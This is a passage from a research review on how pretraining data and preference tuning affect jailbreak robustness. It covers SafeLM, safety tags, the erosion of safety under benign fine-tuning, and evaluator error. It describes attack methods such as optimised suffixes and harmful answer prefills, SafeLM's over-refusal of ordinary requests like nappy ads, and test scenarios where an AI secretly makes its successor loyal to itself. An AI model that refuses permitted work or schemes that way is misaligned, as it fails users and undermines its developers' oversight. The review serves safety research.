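| | Standard base model | Safety-oriented base model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before DPO | 40% | 10% |
| ASR after DPO | 4% | 2% |
| ASR after benign fine-tuning | 36% | 6% |
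| DPO's gain in percentage points | 36 | 8 |
| Points kept after benign fine-tuning | 4 (11%) | 4 (50%) |
| DPO's gain in log-odds | 2.77 | 1.69 |
| Log-odds kept after benign fine-tuning | 0.17 (6%) | 0.55 (33%) |

The log-odds of an ASR $p$ are $L(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, using the natural logarithm, and the share of DPO's gain that a model keeps is

$$\frac{L(\text{before DPO})-L(\text{after benign fine-tuning})}{L(\text{before DPO})-L(\text{after DPO})}$$

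For the standard model, this is $(-0.41+0.58)/(-0.41+3.18)$, or about 6%. For the safety-oriented model, it is $(-2.20+2.75)/(-2.20+3.89)$, or about 33%.

Both models finish 4 points below their starting level, so in percentage points DPO left the same lasting benefit in each. In log-odds, the benefit is more than three times as large in the safety-oriented model, because a fall from 10% to 6% prevents four in ten of the successful attacks, while a fall from 40% to 36% prevents only one in ten. A school that wants to know how many harmful answers its pupils might receive should look at percentage points. Log-odds are the more natural choice for telling the hypotheses apart, since DPO's ideal solution multiplies the odds of refusing by a fixed factor. But real training runs depart from that ideal, so a conclusion that holds on only one scale is weak.

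The models' attack success rates are 30 points apart after benign fine-tuning, but they were already 30 points apart before DPO. In log-odds, the gap grew only from 1.79 to 2.18, so about four fifths of the final gap existed before DPO. Most of the safety-oriented model's low final attack success rate therefore comes from its pretraining, not from retaining more of what DPO taught it.

Even the remaining fifth may have nothing to do with DPO, because benign fine-tuning can change the ASR of a model that skipped DPO. It might teach a rambling base model to answer questions, including harmful ones, or to treat every request as an arithmetic problem. Each base model therefore needs a second copy that skips DPO and receives the same benign fine-tuning. If the ASR of the safety-oriented model's copy also fell from 10% to 6%, none of DPO's effect would have survived, despite the calculated 33%.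 If it rose to 20%, DPO would account for the difference between 20% and 6%, a lasting effect of 1.37 in log-odds rather than 0.55. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues include such a copy in the three stages they measured.

### Differences hidden near zero

In a test of 200 requests, the invented attack success rates after DPO would mean eight harmful answers from the standard model and four from the safety-oriented one. The 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 2–8% and 1–5%, so 200 requests are too few to tell the two models apart.

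Log-odds make the problem more visible because they magnify differences between rates near zero. If the safety-oriented model had given one harmful answer instead of four, DPO's gain would have been 3.10 rather than 1.69. That would have exceeded the standard model's 2.77 and reversed the conclusion about which model DPO helped more. With no harmful answers, the log-odds would have no finite value, although the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.5%.

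A larger test helps if its requests differ from one another. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, are for instructions on making the same kind of weapon. A model's answers to these 24 requests are unlikely to be independent.

When attack success is near zero, another way to measure it is to sample many answers to each request and count a success if any of them is harmful. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues use this calculation to criticise a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one. In their own test, Llama 2 7B Chat gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of unaltered requests when they sampled 50 answers to each, whereas an earlier study had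 reported 31% for one answer. Repeated sampling can show a difference between two models that both look perfectly safe on a single try, provided that both get the same number of tries and the same sampling settings.

### How judge errors distort the comparison

Let $a$ be the true ASR, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of other answers that it wrongly flags as harmful. On average, the measured ASR is then

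$$s\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. It misses 24% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, it misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones.

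A judge with the same error rates for both models can also bias the two-base experiment, because false alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the safety-oriented model's true attack success rate fell from 10% to 2%, the measured rate would fall from 13.5% to 6.7%, and DPO's gain would shrink from 1.69 to 0.78 in log-odds. The standard model's gain would shrink less, from 2.77 to 1.94. An imperfect judge can therefore make DPO appear to improve safer models less than it does, which would hide strengthening.

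A false-alarm rate of 5% is optimistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same 400 human-labelled answers, and the best one wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. That judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier, which Sam and colleagues used.

Keyword matching is much less reliable, because it counts every answer without a stock refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues found that it overstated harm by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human ratings, while their own model-based judge overstated it by 0.012. Their judge gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared judges with human labels in *SORRY-Bench*, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for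 chance. Keyword matching scored 37%, GPT-4o 79% and a small model fine-tuned for the task 81%.

Judges do worse on the answers that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, against more than 6,000 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge, which matters here because most of the evidence comes from small models. But the title exaggerates the general problem. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. This selection probably explains much of the gap between these results and Mu's. It also makes it impossible to tell from the study how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

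Missed harm is a particular concern when the two models write differently. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 answers in other styles without changing whether people considered them harmful. When the answers read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones instead of 12%. Safety-oriented pretraining can also change a model's style. Maini and colleagues, for example, rewrote harmful web pages as conversations, podcasts and classroom lectures. A model trained on such text might get a lower ASR partly because the judge is less reliable on that style. Researchers can check this by having people label a sample of answers from both models at every stage, which would also show the judge's error rates for each model.

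### Other reasons for a low ASR

Incoherent answers could account for the whole gap in ASR between two base models. Suppose both comply with two thirds of the harmful requests they answer coherently. If one answers coherently 60% of the time and the other 15%, their ASRs are 40% and 10%, the same gap as in the worked example, although neither is more likely to refuse when it answers coherently. Xie and colleagues saw this effect in chat models. When they encoded the requests in ways that most of the models could not understand, the answers were often nonsense, and compliance fell by 15–68 percentage points. For this reason, *Beyond Safe Data* reports both the rate of answers without a refusal and the rate of harmful answers. Reporting incoherent answers as a separate category would be clearer still.

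Test sets can also inflate the ASR by including requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity and found that only one clearly violated the policy. Answering such requests does not make a model unsafe, and tuning it to refuse them produces over-refusal that looks like a safety gain. Researchers therefore also need to test harmless requests at every stage. Sam and colleagues had a judge sort responses to harmless requests into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. Models trained on the safety-oriented text earlier in pretraining complied slightly more often, so a general tendency to refuse probably does not explain their results after benign fine-tuning.

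The prompt format can change the attack success rate (ASR) without any change in the weights. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the markers that normally surround a request raised compliance by 7–30 points in Llama 2 and Gemma chat models. If benign fine-tuning introduces a new format, some of the later rise in ASR may come from the format rather than from lost safety.

Overlap between test and training requests can favour one of the two models. Safety-oriented pretraining may include written refusals of harmful requests, and a model that has seen requests like those in the test will look safer than it would on unfamiliar ones. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, since test sets often rework requests from older collections. A stricter test would exclude an entire kind of harm, such as fraud, from both the safety-oriented text and the tuning data, then measure the ASR on that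 kind alone.

The amount of training data is another confounder. SafeLM was pretrained on about six times as many tokens as the models that *Beyond Safe Data* compared it with, so differences between them cannot be attributed to the safety methods alone. Sam and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem, because the models that started seeing safety-oriented text earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. Isolating timing would require giving every model the same amount of this text and varying only when it appears in pretraining.

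### Which results would favour which hypothesis

The standard model's invented attack success rates of 40%, 4% and 36% can be a baseline for each hypothesis's predictions about a safety-oriented model that starts at 10%.

| Hypothesis | ASR after DPO | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Strengthening | Below 0.7% | Below 8.6% |
| Overlay | About 4% | About 10% |

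*Simple addition divides the odds by the same factors as in the standard model, 16 after DPO and 1.19 after benign fine-tuning.*

The invented results for the safety-oriented model, 2% and 6%, fit none of these rows. The 2% is higher than simple addition predicts, which counts against strengthening and is closer to overlay, but the 6% is lower than it predicts, which favours strengthening. A real experiment could easily produce this mixture, for example if safer pretraining made refusals more durable without making them easier to teach.

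Benign fine-tuning erodes safety in both invented models. To show that DPO does too, researchers would need to find more harmful answers and fewer refusals after DPO than at the SFT checkpoint.

Even an exact match with one row would not identify a mechanism. Supplying the opening words of a refusal was enough to make base models look safe, so a low ASR can come from a change to a few tokens or from a much deeper one. Results can look like overlay even if tuning reuses the base model's refusal mechanism, because a long enough DPO run may push every model to the same low ASR. They can also look like strengthening if the safety-oriented model contains less knowledge of how to do harm, since benign fine-tuning would then have less to bring back. To connect the behaviour to a mechanism, researchers could remove the refusal circuit from both base models before tuning and see whether the safety-oriented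 one still ends up with a lower ASR.

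## Safety-oriented base models and what survives benign fine-tuning

The best-known implementation of the two-base design is SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Maini and colleagues. After safety tuning, SafeLM and an ordinary model both refused almost all harmful requests. Further training on school mathematics undid much of the ordinary model's safety but little of SafeLM's. Later studies varied the timing and form of safety text in pretraining, and tested whether other models can acquire the same robustness. These studies all used SFT rather than DPO, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

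### Building SafeLM

Maini and colleagues started from the training data of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The data include educational web pages, code and mathematics. They used two classifiers to score each web document's risk from 0 to 5 and kept the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also flags some harmless pages.

Another language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to add context and warnings, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents scored 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the behaviour, which they call moral education data.

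They also inserted a special token at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, to mark it as potentially unsafe. The idea of labelling pretraining text this way goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to an automatic score, so that a model could learn from offensive text without imitating it. Text that a 124-million-parameter model wrote after the "good" marker had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model.

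Korbak and colleagues also trained models with the markers only in the last half or last tenth of training, and these did worse. In a test of how much personal information the models leaked, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. The late-marker models also had fewer markers in total, so the comparison does not show whether the timing or the number of markers made the difference.

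SafeBeam, a version of beam search for SafeLM, uses the model's tag to filter out potentially unsafe text during generation. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. SafeBeam first checks how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half where it is most likely, and then keeps the most probable of the rest. This protection depends partly on how the provider runs the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it without SafeBeam.

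### Attack success at three stages

Maini and colleagues used supervised learning to fine-tune SafeLM and a standard model on the same data, which consisted of ordinary conversations mixed with roughly 10% safety examples. They then trained both models on GSM8K.

| Stage | Test | Standard model | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Completion prompts | 44% | 11% |
| After safety SFT | Direct requests | Near zero | Near zero |
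| After GSM8K | Direct requests | 38.8% | About 8% |

*Attack success rate (ASR).*

The safety gap between the standard model and SafeLM was almost the same after fine-tuning on GSM8K as between the base models. The standard model's odds of a harmful answer were 6.4 times SafeLM's before tuning and 6.9 times after GSM8K. Each model also ended slightly below its own starting level. This is close to what we would expect if preference tuning overlays the safety learned in pretraining, and it gives little support to the idea that tuning strengthens it. But the test changed between the two stages, so the similar gaps could be a coincidence.

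The middle row is also less certain than it looks. Maini and colleagues describe the standard model's ASR after SFT as near zero, but they also write that fine-tuning on GSM8K nearly quadrupled it, which would put it at about 10%.

In a rerun, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Can Native Safety Travel?*) found the same ranking at much lower ASRs. They compared the released SafeLM with the public SmolLM2 of the same size after equivalent safety SFT, using the same four sets of harmful requests. One pass through GSM8K raised average ASR from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM and from 2.58% to 14.16% for SmolLM2. How much safety a model loses to training on GSM8K evidently depends on details such as the learning rate, so neither 38.8% nor 14.16% is a general estimate of the damage.

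### Which ingredients mattered

Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time and measured the ASR after GSM8K.

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a risk score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing all the risky documents made the model slightly less safe. The researchers attribute this to the model being unable to learn how to respond to harmful text without being trained on any. A five-point difference between two pretraining runs would be weak evidence alone, but Sam and colleagues, an overlapping team, also found that their least safe base model was the one pretrained only on safe data.

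Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their own figures show that it lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten documents. The smaller gain may partly reflect the order of the steps, since moral education came last and covers much of the same material as the dialogues.

The refusal dialogues also make pretraining harder to distinguish from tuning. A model learns from them by predicting each token of a written refusal, just as it does in safety SFT. Part of SafeLM's advantage may therefore come from receiving the same training earlier and in much larger amounts, rather than from anything special about pretraining.

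The tags account for the remaining fall in ASR, from 20.0% to about 8%. To test whether the tags had to be there from the start, Maini and colleagues added them only during SFT to a model with standard pretraining. Its ASR after GSM8K was about 30%, nearly four times SafeLM's. But "standard pretraining" suggests that this model also lacked the rewritten text and the dialogues. If so, its baseline is 38.8%, and late tags would have lowered the ASR by about 9 points, compared with about 12 for early tags. Early tags would still look better, especially in log-odds (a fall of about 1.1 compared with 0.4), but most of the nearly fourfold difference would be due to the rewritten text and the dialogues.

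### When safety text enters pretraining

Sam and colleagues pretrained their models on 600 billion tokens and introduced SafeLM's ingredients after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, the models were trained only on the safest documents. A fourth model, labelled 100%, was trained only on those documents throughout.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and after SFT and GSM8K the 20% start did best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages. Under suffix attacks, timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the other two.

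The researchers suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, because it can then connect safety text to stable concepts, which makes the safety training harder to undo. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, which should improve with longer training. Neither idea explains why a 0% start gave SafeBeam its best results on plain requests but not against suffixes. With so few pretraining runs, some of these reversals may be due to chance.

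Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activations to separate safe from unsafe web text. The probes did better the earlier the safety text began in pretraining, most clearly in the final layer and in models trained with tags. However, the model with the most separable representations was not the one that best kept its safety under ordinary sampling after fine-tuning on GSM8K. As in the studies of chat models, representing harm clearly did not ensure safe behavior. SafeBeam may have benefited from the early start because it uses the tag to read the model's assessment of harm directly, instead of relying on the model to refuse.

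### Harmful answers from safe data

*Beyond Safe Data*, published in June 2026, tested whether a model would be safe if filtering and rewriting could make its pretraining corpus completely safe. The test used an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld, where the researchers controlled every fact. They trained 135-million-parameter models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about invented drugs and their effects.

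A statement can go forwards, from a drug to its effect, or backwards, from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only backward statements about dangerous effects count as harmful, because they explain how to hurt someone. For example, "Drug B leads to heart failure" is an acceptable warning, but naming drug B in reply to a request for something that causes heart failure is harmful. SFT taught every model to refuse such requests.

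| Pretraining data | ASR when the answer is begun for the model | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of dangerous effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful statements removed, safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The training data for the model in the first row contained no harmful statements. The model learned from forward statements that drug B causes heart failure, and from harmless examples how to reason from an effect back to a drug. By combining the two, it could answer the harmful question once something bypassed its refusal. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect prevented this, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9% because the model could no longer warn about side effects.

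Rewriting was worse than removal in MedSafetyWorld but better in SafeLM's ablation, and the two tests measure different things. In MedSafetyWorld, an attack succeeds if the model names the right drug, and a rewritten warning still connects the drug with the effect. SafeLM's test measures whether the model complies with harmful requests, and training on text that discusses harm responsibly may make it less likely to comply even while teaching it the relevant facts. The MedSafetyWorld experiment is therefore good evidence that safe text can produce harmful capability, but weak evidence about whether rewriting makes a real model more willing to use it.

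### Practising safety judgements during pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes Safety Reflection Pretraining, the last row of the table. A small classifier reads the pretraining text in segments of up to about 100 words and adds a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. The text ends after an "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it is unsafe. SafeLM's tags, by contrast, appear at random places and may come before the harmful passage they mark.

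The SFT data contain the same verdicts, so pretraining on them may add nothing. To find out, the researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text, with and without verdicts, and then tuned each kind with and without them.

| Attack | No verdicts | Pretraining only | SFT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer begun harmfully | 64.2% | 65.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
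| Optimised suffix, DirectHarm4 requests | 21.2% | 22.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 35.7% | 60.2% | 7.4% | 1.6% |

Adding verdicts to pretraining did not improve safety after ordinary SFT, but it made SFT with verdicts much more effective. When attacks began the model's answer with harmful text, adding verdicts to SFT cut their odds of success by a factor of about 8 in the ordinary base model and about 23 in the one pretrained with verdicts. The reduction was also larger in the model pretrained with verdicts for both kinds of suffix attack. This is what one would expect if tuning strengthens the safety learned in pretraining.

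However, SFT strengthened a habit of writing verdicts in a fixed format, which the researchers had deliberately put into both stages, rather than a tendency to refuse that arose from ordinary text. The "pretraining only" column suggests that pretraining matters only if tuning uses the same habit. A developer who adds safety judgements to pretraining and then runs standard preference tuning on refusals might gain nothing from the addition.

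Pretraining also improved the judgements. The model that had practised them in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the model that learned them only in SFT. The reduction in attack success held from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, larger models learned to classify better from SFT alone, so the gain from pretraining on verdicts may shrink in commercial models.

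The habit did not survive fine-tuning on GSM8K without the provider's safety examples and changed prompt format. The model's attack success rate rose to 20.75%, and a variant whose verdicts also included a short hint about the next passage reached 33.5%.

### Costs in capability and over-refusal

Maini and colleagues report that safety pretraining did not reduce SafeLM's general ability. Their model trained on the original data averaged 42.8% across nine standard benchmarks, and the one trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9%. They also tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no increase in refusals. In their introduction, however, they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

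Later tests found larger problems. In *Beyond Safe Data*, SafeLM gave helpful answers to 88.7% of 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate, and to help advertise nappies, on the grounds that they are a children's product. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as format requirements, SafeLM scored 13.1%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary model.

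The over-refusal is compatible with the original result because the two tests used different requests. Researchers who check only harmless requests about sensitive topics can miss refusals of requests about nappies. But over-refusal probably does not explain most of the IFEval gap, because a five-point fall in helpfulness is too small to halve a score. The two models also had different SFT data, so the weakness in following instructions need not come from pretraining. In the same evaluation, a judge preferred SafeLM's answers to a fixed competitor's 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model.

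The loss of capability looks even greater in Shang and colleagues' results. After equivalent tuning, SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, SafeLM scored 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They present this as a trade-off between safety and capability.

That reading does not fit the original ablation. The model that Maini and colleagues trained on unaltered data scored only 27.4% on MMLU, so the safety text cannot be what kept SafeLM near chance. A likelier cause is shorter training, since SafeLM was trained on about 600 billion tokens and the public SmolLM2 model on about 11 trillion. Among models trained equally long, there is little sign that safety text lowers performance in general. In the timing study, the model that had safety text from the start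 averaged 37.2% across seven benchmarks and the safe-only model 36.1%, with most of the difference coming from a trivia test.

The same mismatch affects the safety comparison. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, SmolLM2 has an ASR of 14.16% and SafeLM has 0.80%, but the models differ in how much they learned as well as in their training data. The original comparison, which has higher ASRs, is fairer.

### Passing SafeLM's robustness to other models

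Few developers will want to pretrain a model again to make it safer. Shang and colleagues therefore tested whether an ordinary model can acquire SafeLM's robustness afterwards, through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match another's (the teacher's) predictions. The student wrote its own answers to prompts from SafeLM's pretraining data. At every token, training moved its probabilities towards those of the SafeLM base model by reducing

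$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_l\,\|\,q_l\big)\Big]$$

where $p_l$ is the student's distribution over the next token at position $l$ and $q_l$ is the teacher's. Because the student writes the text, it gets corrected in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ordinary SFT on conversations and refusals ran alongside, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 0.7 for distillation, to preserve the student's general abilities.

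| Training of SmolLM2 | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | Rise in points | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety SFT only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| Distillation from SafeLM on the student's answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |
| Distillation from SafeLM on the teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| Distillation from a safety-tuned ordinary model | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |

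Distillation helped only when it used both SafeLM as the teacher and the student's own answers. The student also kept the general ability it had before distillation, scoring 48.20% on the benchmarks compared with SafeLM's 27.42%.

In the headline comparison, the distilled student's ASR rose by 5.00 percentage points during GSM8K training and the SFT-only model's by 11.58. However, the student's odds of a harmful answer rose more, about 34-fold compared with about sixfold. The 34-fold figure is very imprecise because the student gave only a handful of harmful answers before this training, all on one of the four test sets. It is safer to say that the student ended with a little over a third of the SFT-only model's ASR than to say that it forgot less.

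The effect was smaller in larger models from a different family. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B had an ASR of 11.57% with distillation and 18.74% without, and Llama-3-8B had 11.86% and 16.66%. Distillation also gave little protection against fine-tuning on harmful data. When harmful examples made up 20% or more of the data, the distilled SmolLM2 was no safer than SmolLM2 with SFT alone, while SafeLM remained much safer.

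The student in this experiment started from an ordinary base model. If safety could last only when a model absorbed it early in pretraining, as the Outer Onion Hypothesis implies, later distillation should have made no difference. Some of SafeLM's durability apparently depends on how a model learns safety, not only on when. Shang and colleagues used only one safety-pretrained teacher, and they leave the effect of later preference optimisation to future work.

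### Drift back towards pretraining

Elasticity could explain why a safer base model stays safer after fine-tuning on mathematics. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term in *Language Models Resist Alignment* for a tuned model's tendency to slip back towards what it learned in pretraining when it is trained further. If they are right, a standard model drifts back to a distribution in which harmful answers are common, and SafeLM to one in which they are rare.

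Their argument treats the model as a program for compressing text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token with probability $p$ needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token the model gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one it gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so the cheapest solution overall favours the largest dataset. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller tuning data and $D_3$ a little new data. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both of the others less well, and

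$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining and tuning data, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million of tuning, the model would lose its fit to the tuning data about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

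The theorem's weakness is that it describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Real training uses them one after another, and the most recent data have a large influence even when there are few examples. If dataset size alone determined the outcome, a few thousand refusals could not have made the base model safe in the first place. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

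Their experiments, all with SFT, looked for two effects. The first is resistance, meaning a model moves back towards its starting point more easily than away from it. They saved Llama models at three points during SFT, then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but sometimes only slightly (0.1719 compared with 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so the earlier versions may have written text that is easier to imitate.

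The other effect is rebound. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, then more slowly. The initial decline was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. However, a higher starting safety score leaves more room for a drop. Training on unsafe answers also lowers safety directly, so these results do not show that a model would lose safety the same way when fine-tuned on benign data such as mathematics.

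Elasticity fits SafeLM's results well, since both models ended near their base levels after GSM8K. It could also explain part of the gap between SafeLM and SmolLM2, because the model with far more pretraining should rebound more strongly. Three other results fit it less well. In Cao and colleagues' bank-robbery example, refusal survived training on school mathematics but not on general instructions, so the content of the new data matters as well as its amount. The model with safety verdicts throughout its pretraining data no longer gave them reliably after GSM8K, though drifting back towards pretraining should have preserved them. The distilled student stayed safer than its SFT-only counterpart, even though both would have drifted back to the same ordinary base model.

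These exceptions might mean that benign fine-tuning weakens any behaviour missing from the new data, whether the model learned it in pretraining or in preference tuning. To distinguish this from elasticity, researchers could check, prompt by prompt, whether a tuned model's answers become more like its base model's during benign fine-tuning. A falling safety score is not enough to tell the two apart, because a model can become less safe without becoming more like its base model.

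## The same safety tuning applied to different base models

The SafeLM experiments compared differently pretrained models after SFT alone. Tice and colleagues also used DPO, so their experiment comes closer to testing whether preference tuning strengthens what a model learned in pretraining. Comparing the safety gap between two models, in log-odds, before and after identical tuning helps distinguish the possible effects. A wider gap would indicate strengthening, an unchanged gap would indicate simple addition, and no remaining gap would indicate an overlay. A gap that shrank without vanishing would mean that pretraining gave the safer model an advantage and tuning overwrote part of it.

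### Four base models and one recipe

The four models in the main experiment have 6.9 billion parameters each. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and they differ only in what that text contained about AI. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, Tice and colleagues used a keyword list to remove text about AI, which cut about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

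To measure the effect, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action.

This test is much easier than an attack because it doesn't disguise harmful requests or try to make the model write anything harmful. A model may also pick the approved answer here but act differently when it has tools and a task. Guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the baseline's 45% may reflect indecision more than a preference for misaligned actions.

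The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each, so recall could explain some of the good scores. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The model with the aligned examples did just as well on those. Its rate was 6%, compared with 40% for the baseline.

All four models then went through the SFT and DPO stages of the Olmo 3 recipe, with about 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of them on safety.

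| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | Tuned, no system prompt | Tuned, "AI assistant" prompt | Tuned, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

*Misalignment rate on the 2,671 questions with matching documents. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation.*

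### A smaller gap after tuning

With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, tuning reduced the baseline's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 34%, while the model with aligned examples stayed at 9%. The baseline's odds of a misaligned choice were about 8 times the other model's before tuning and about 5 times afterwards. With no system prompt, they were only 3.5 times as high. The gap shrank but remained large, so this result shows that the model with aligned examples had a better starting point. It does not show that tuning strengthened that model's safety, and the gap is too large for tuning to have completely overlaid what the models learned in pretraining.

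However, tuning had so little effect on this test that the experiment could hardly have detected strengthening. The base models' prompt told them they were an AI, so the fairest comparison is with the "AI assistant" prompt. On that comparison, tuning lowered the baseline's rate by less than four points and left the rate of the model without AI text almost unchanged. Tice and colleagues note that the safety data in the Olmo 3 recipe mostly concern misuse, such as toxic language and dangerous instructions, while their questions concern deception and power-seeking.

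The DPO settings may also have preserved the gap between the base models. The training run used a $\beta$ of 5, fifty times the default of Rafailov and colleagues. In the ideal solution, if people prefer one kind of answer 90% of the time, its odds rise by a factor of $9^{1/5}$, or about 1.6, compared with 3.5 billion at the default. This assumes the standard DPO loss. Some versions average the log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, which makes a $\beta$ of 5 act like 0.05 for a 100-token answer. If the run used the standard loss, the gap may have survived mainly because DPO changed the models little. The published rates describe the finished models, so they also don't show how much of the change came from SFT.

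For comparison with the 9%, the public models OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B had misalignment rates of 7.7% and 13.3% with the same prompt, although neither was trained on the synthetic documents. Both are more capable than the four models in the experiment and had more post-training. Ordinary improvements in training can apparently achieve about as much on these questions as the aligned examples did.

### Why one model got worse and another overtook the baseline

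Two of the results look odd. The model with aligned examples became slightly more misaligned during tuning, at least without the most favourable prompt. The model with misaligned examples was more misaligned than the baseline before tuning and less misaligned after it.

Tice and colleagues attribute the first result to the mismatch between the tuning data and the test. Results from their additional models suggest a more general explanation. For these models, they included the synthetic text either only in midtraining or only after it, as half of a final billion training tokens.

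| Synthetic text | When it appeared | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
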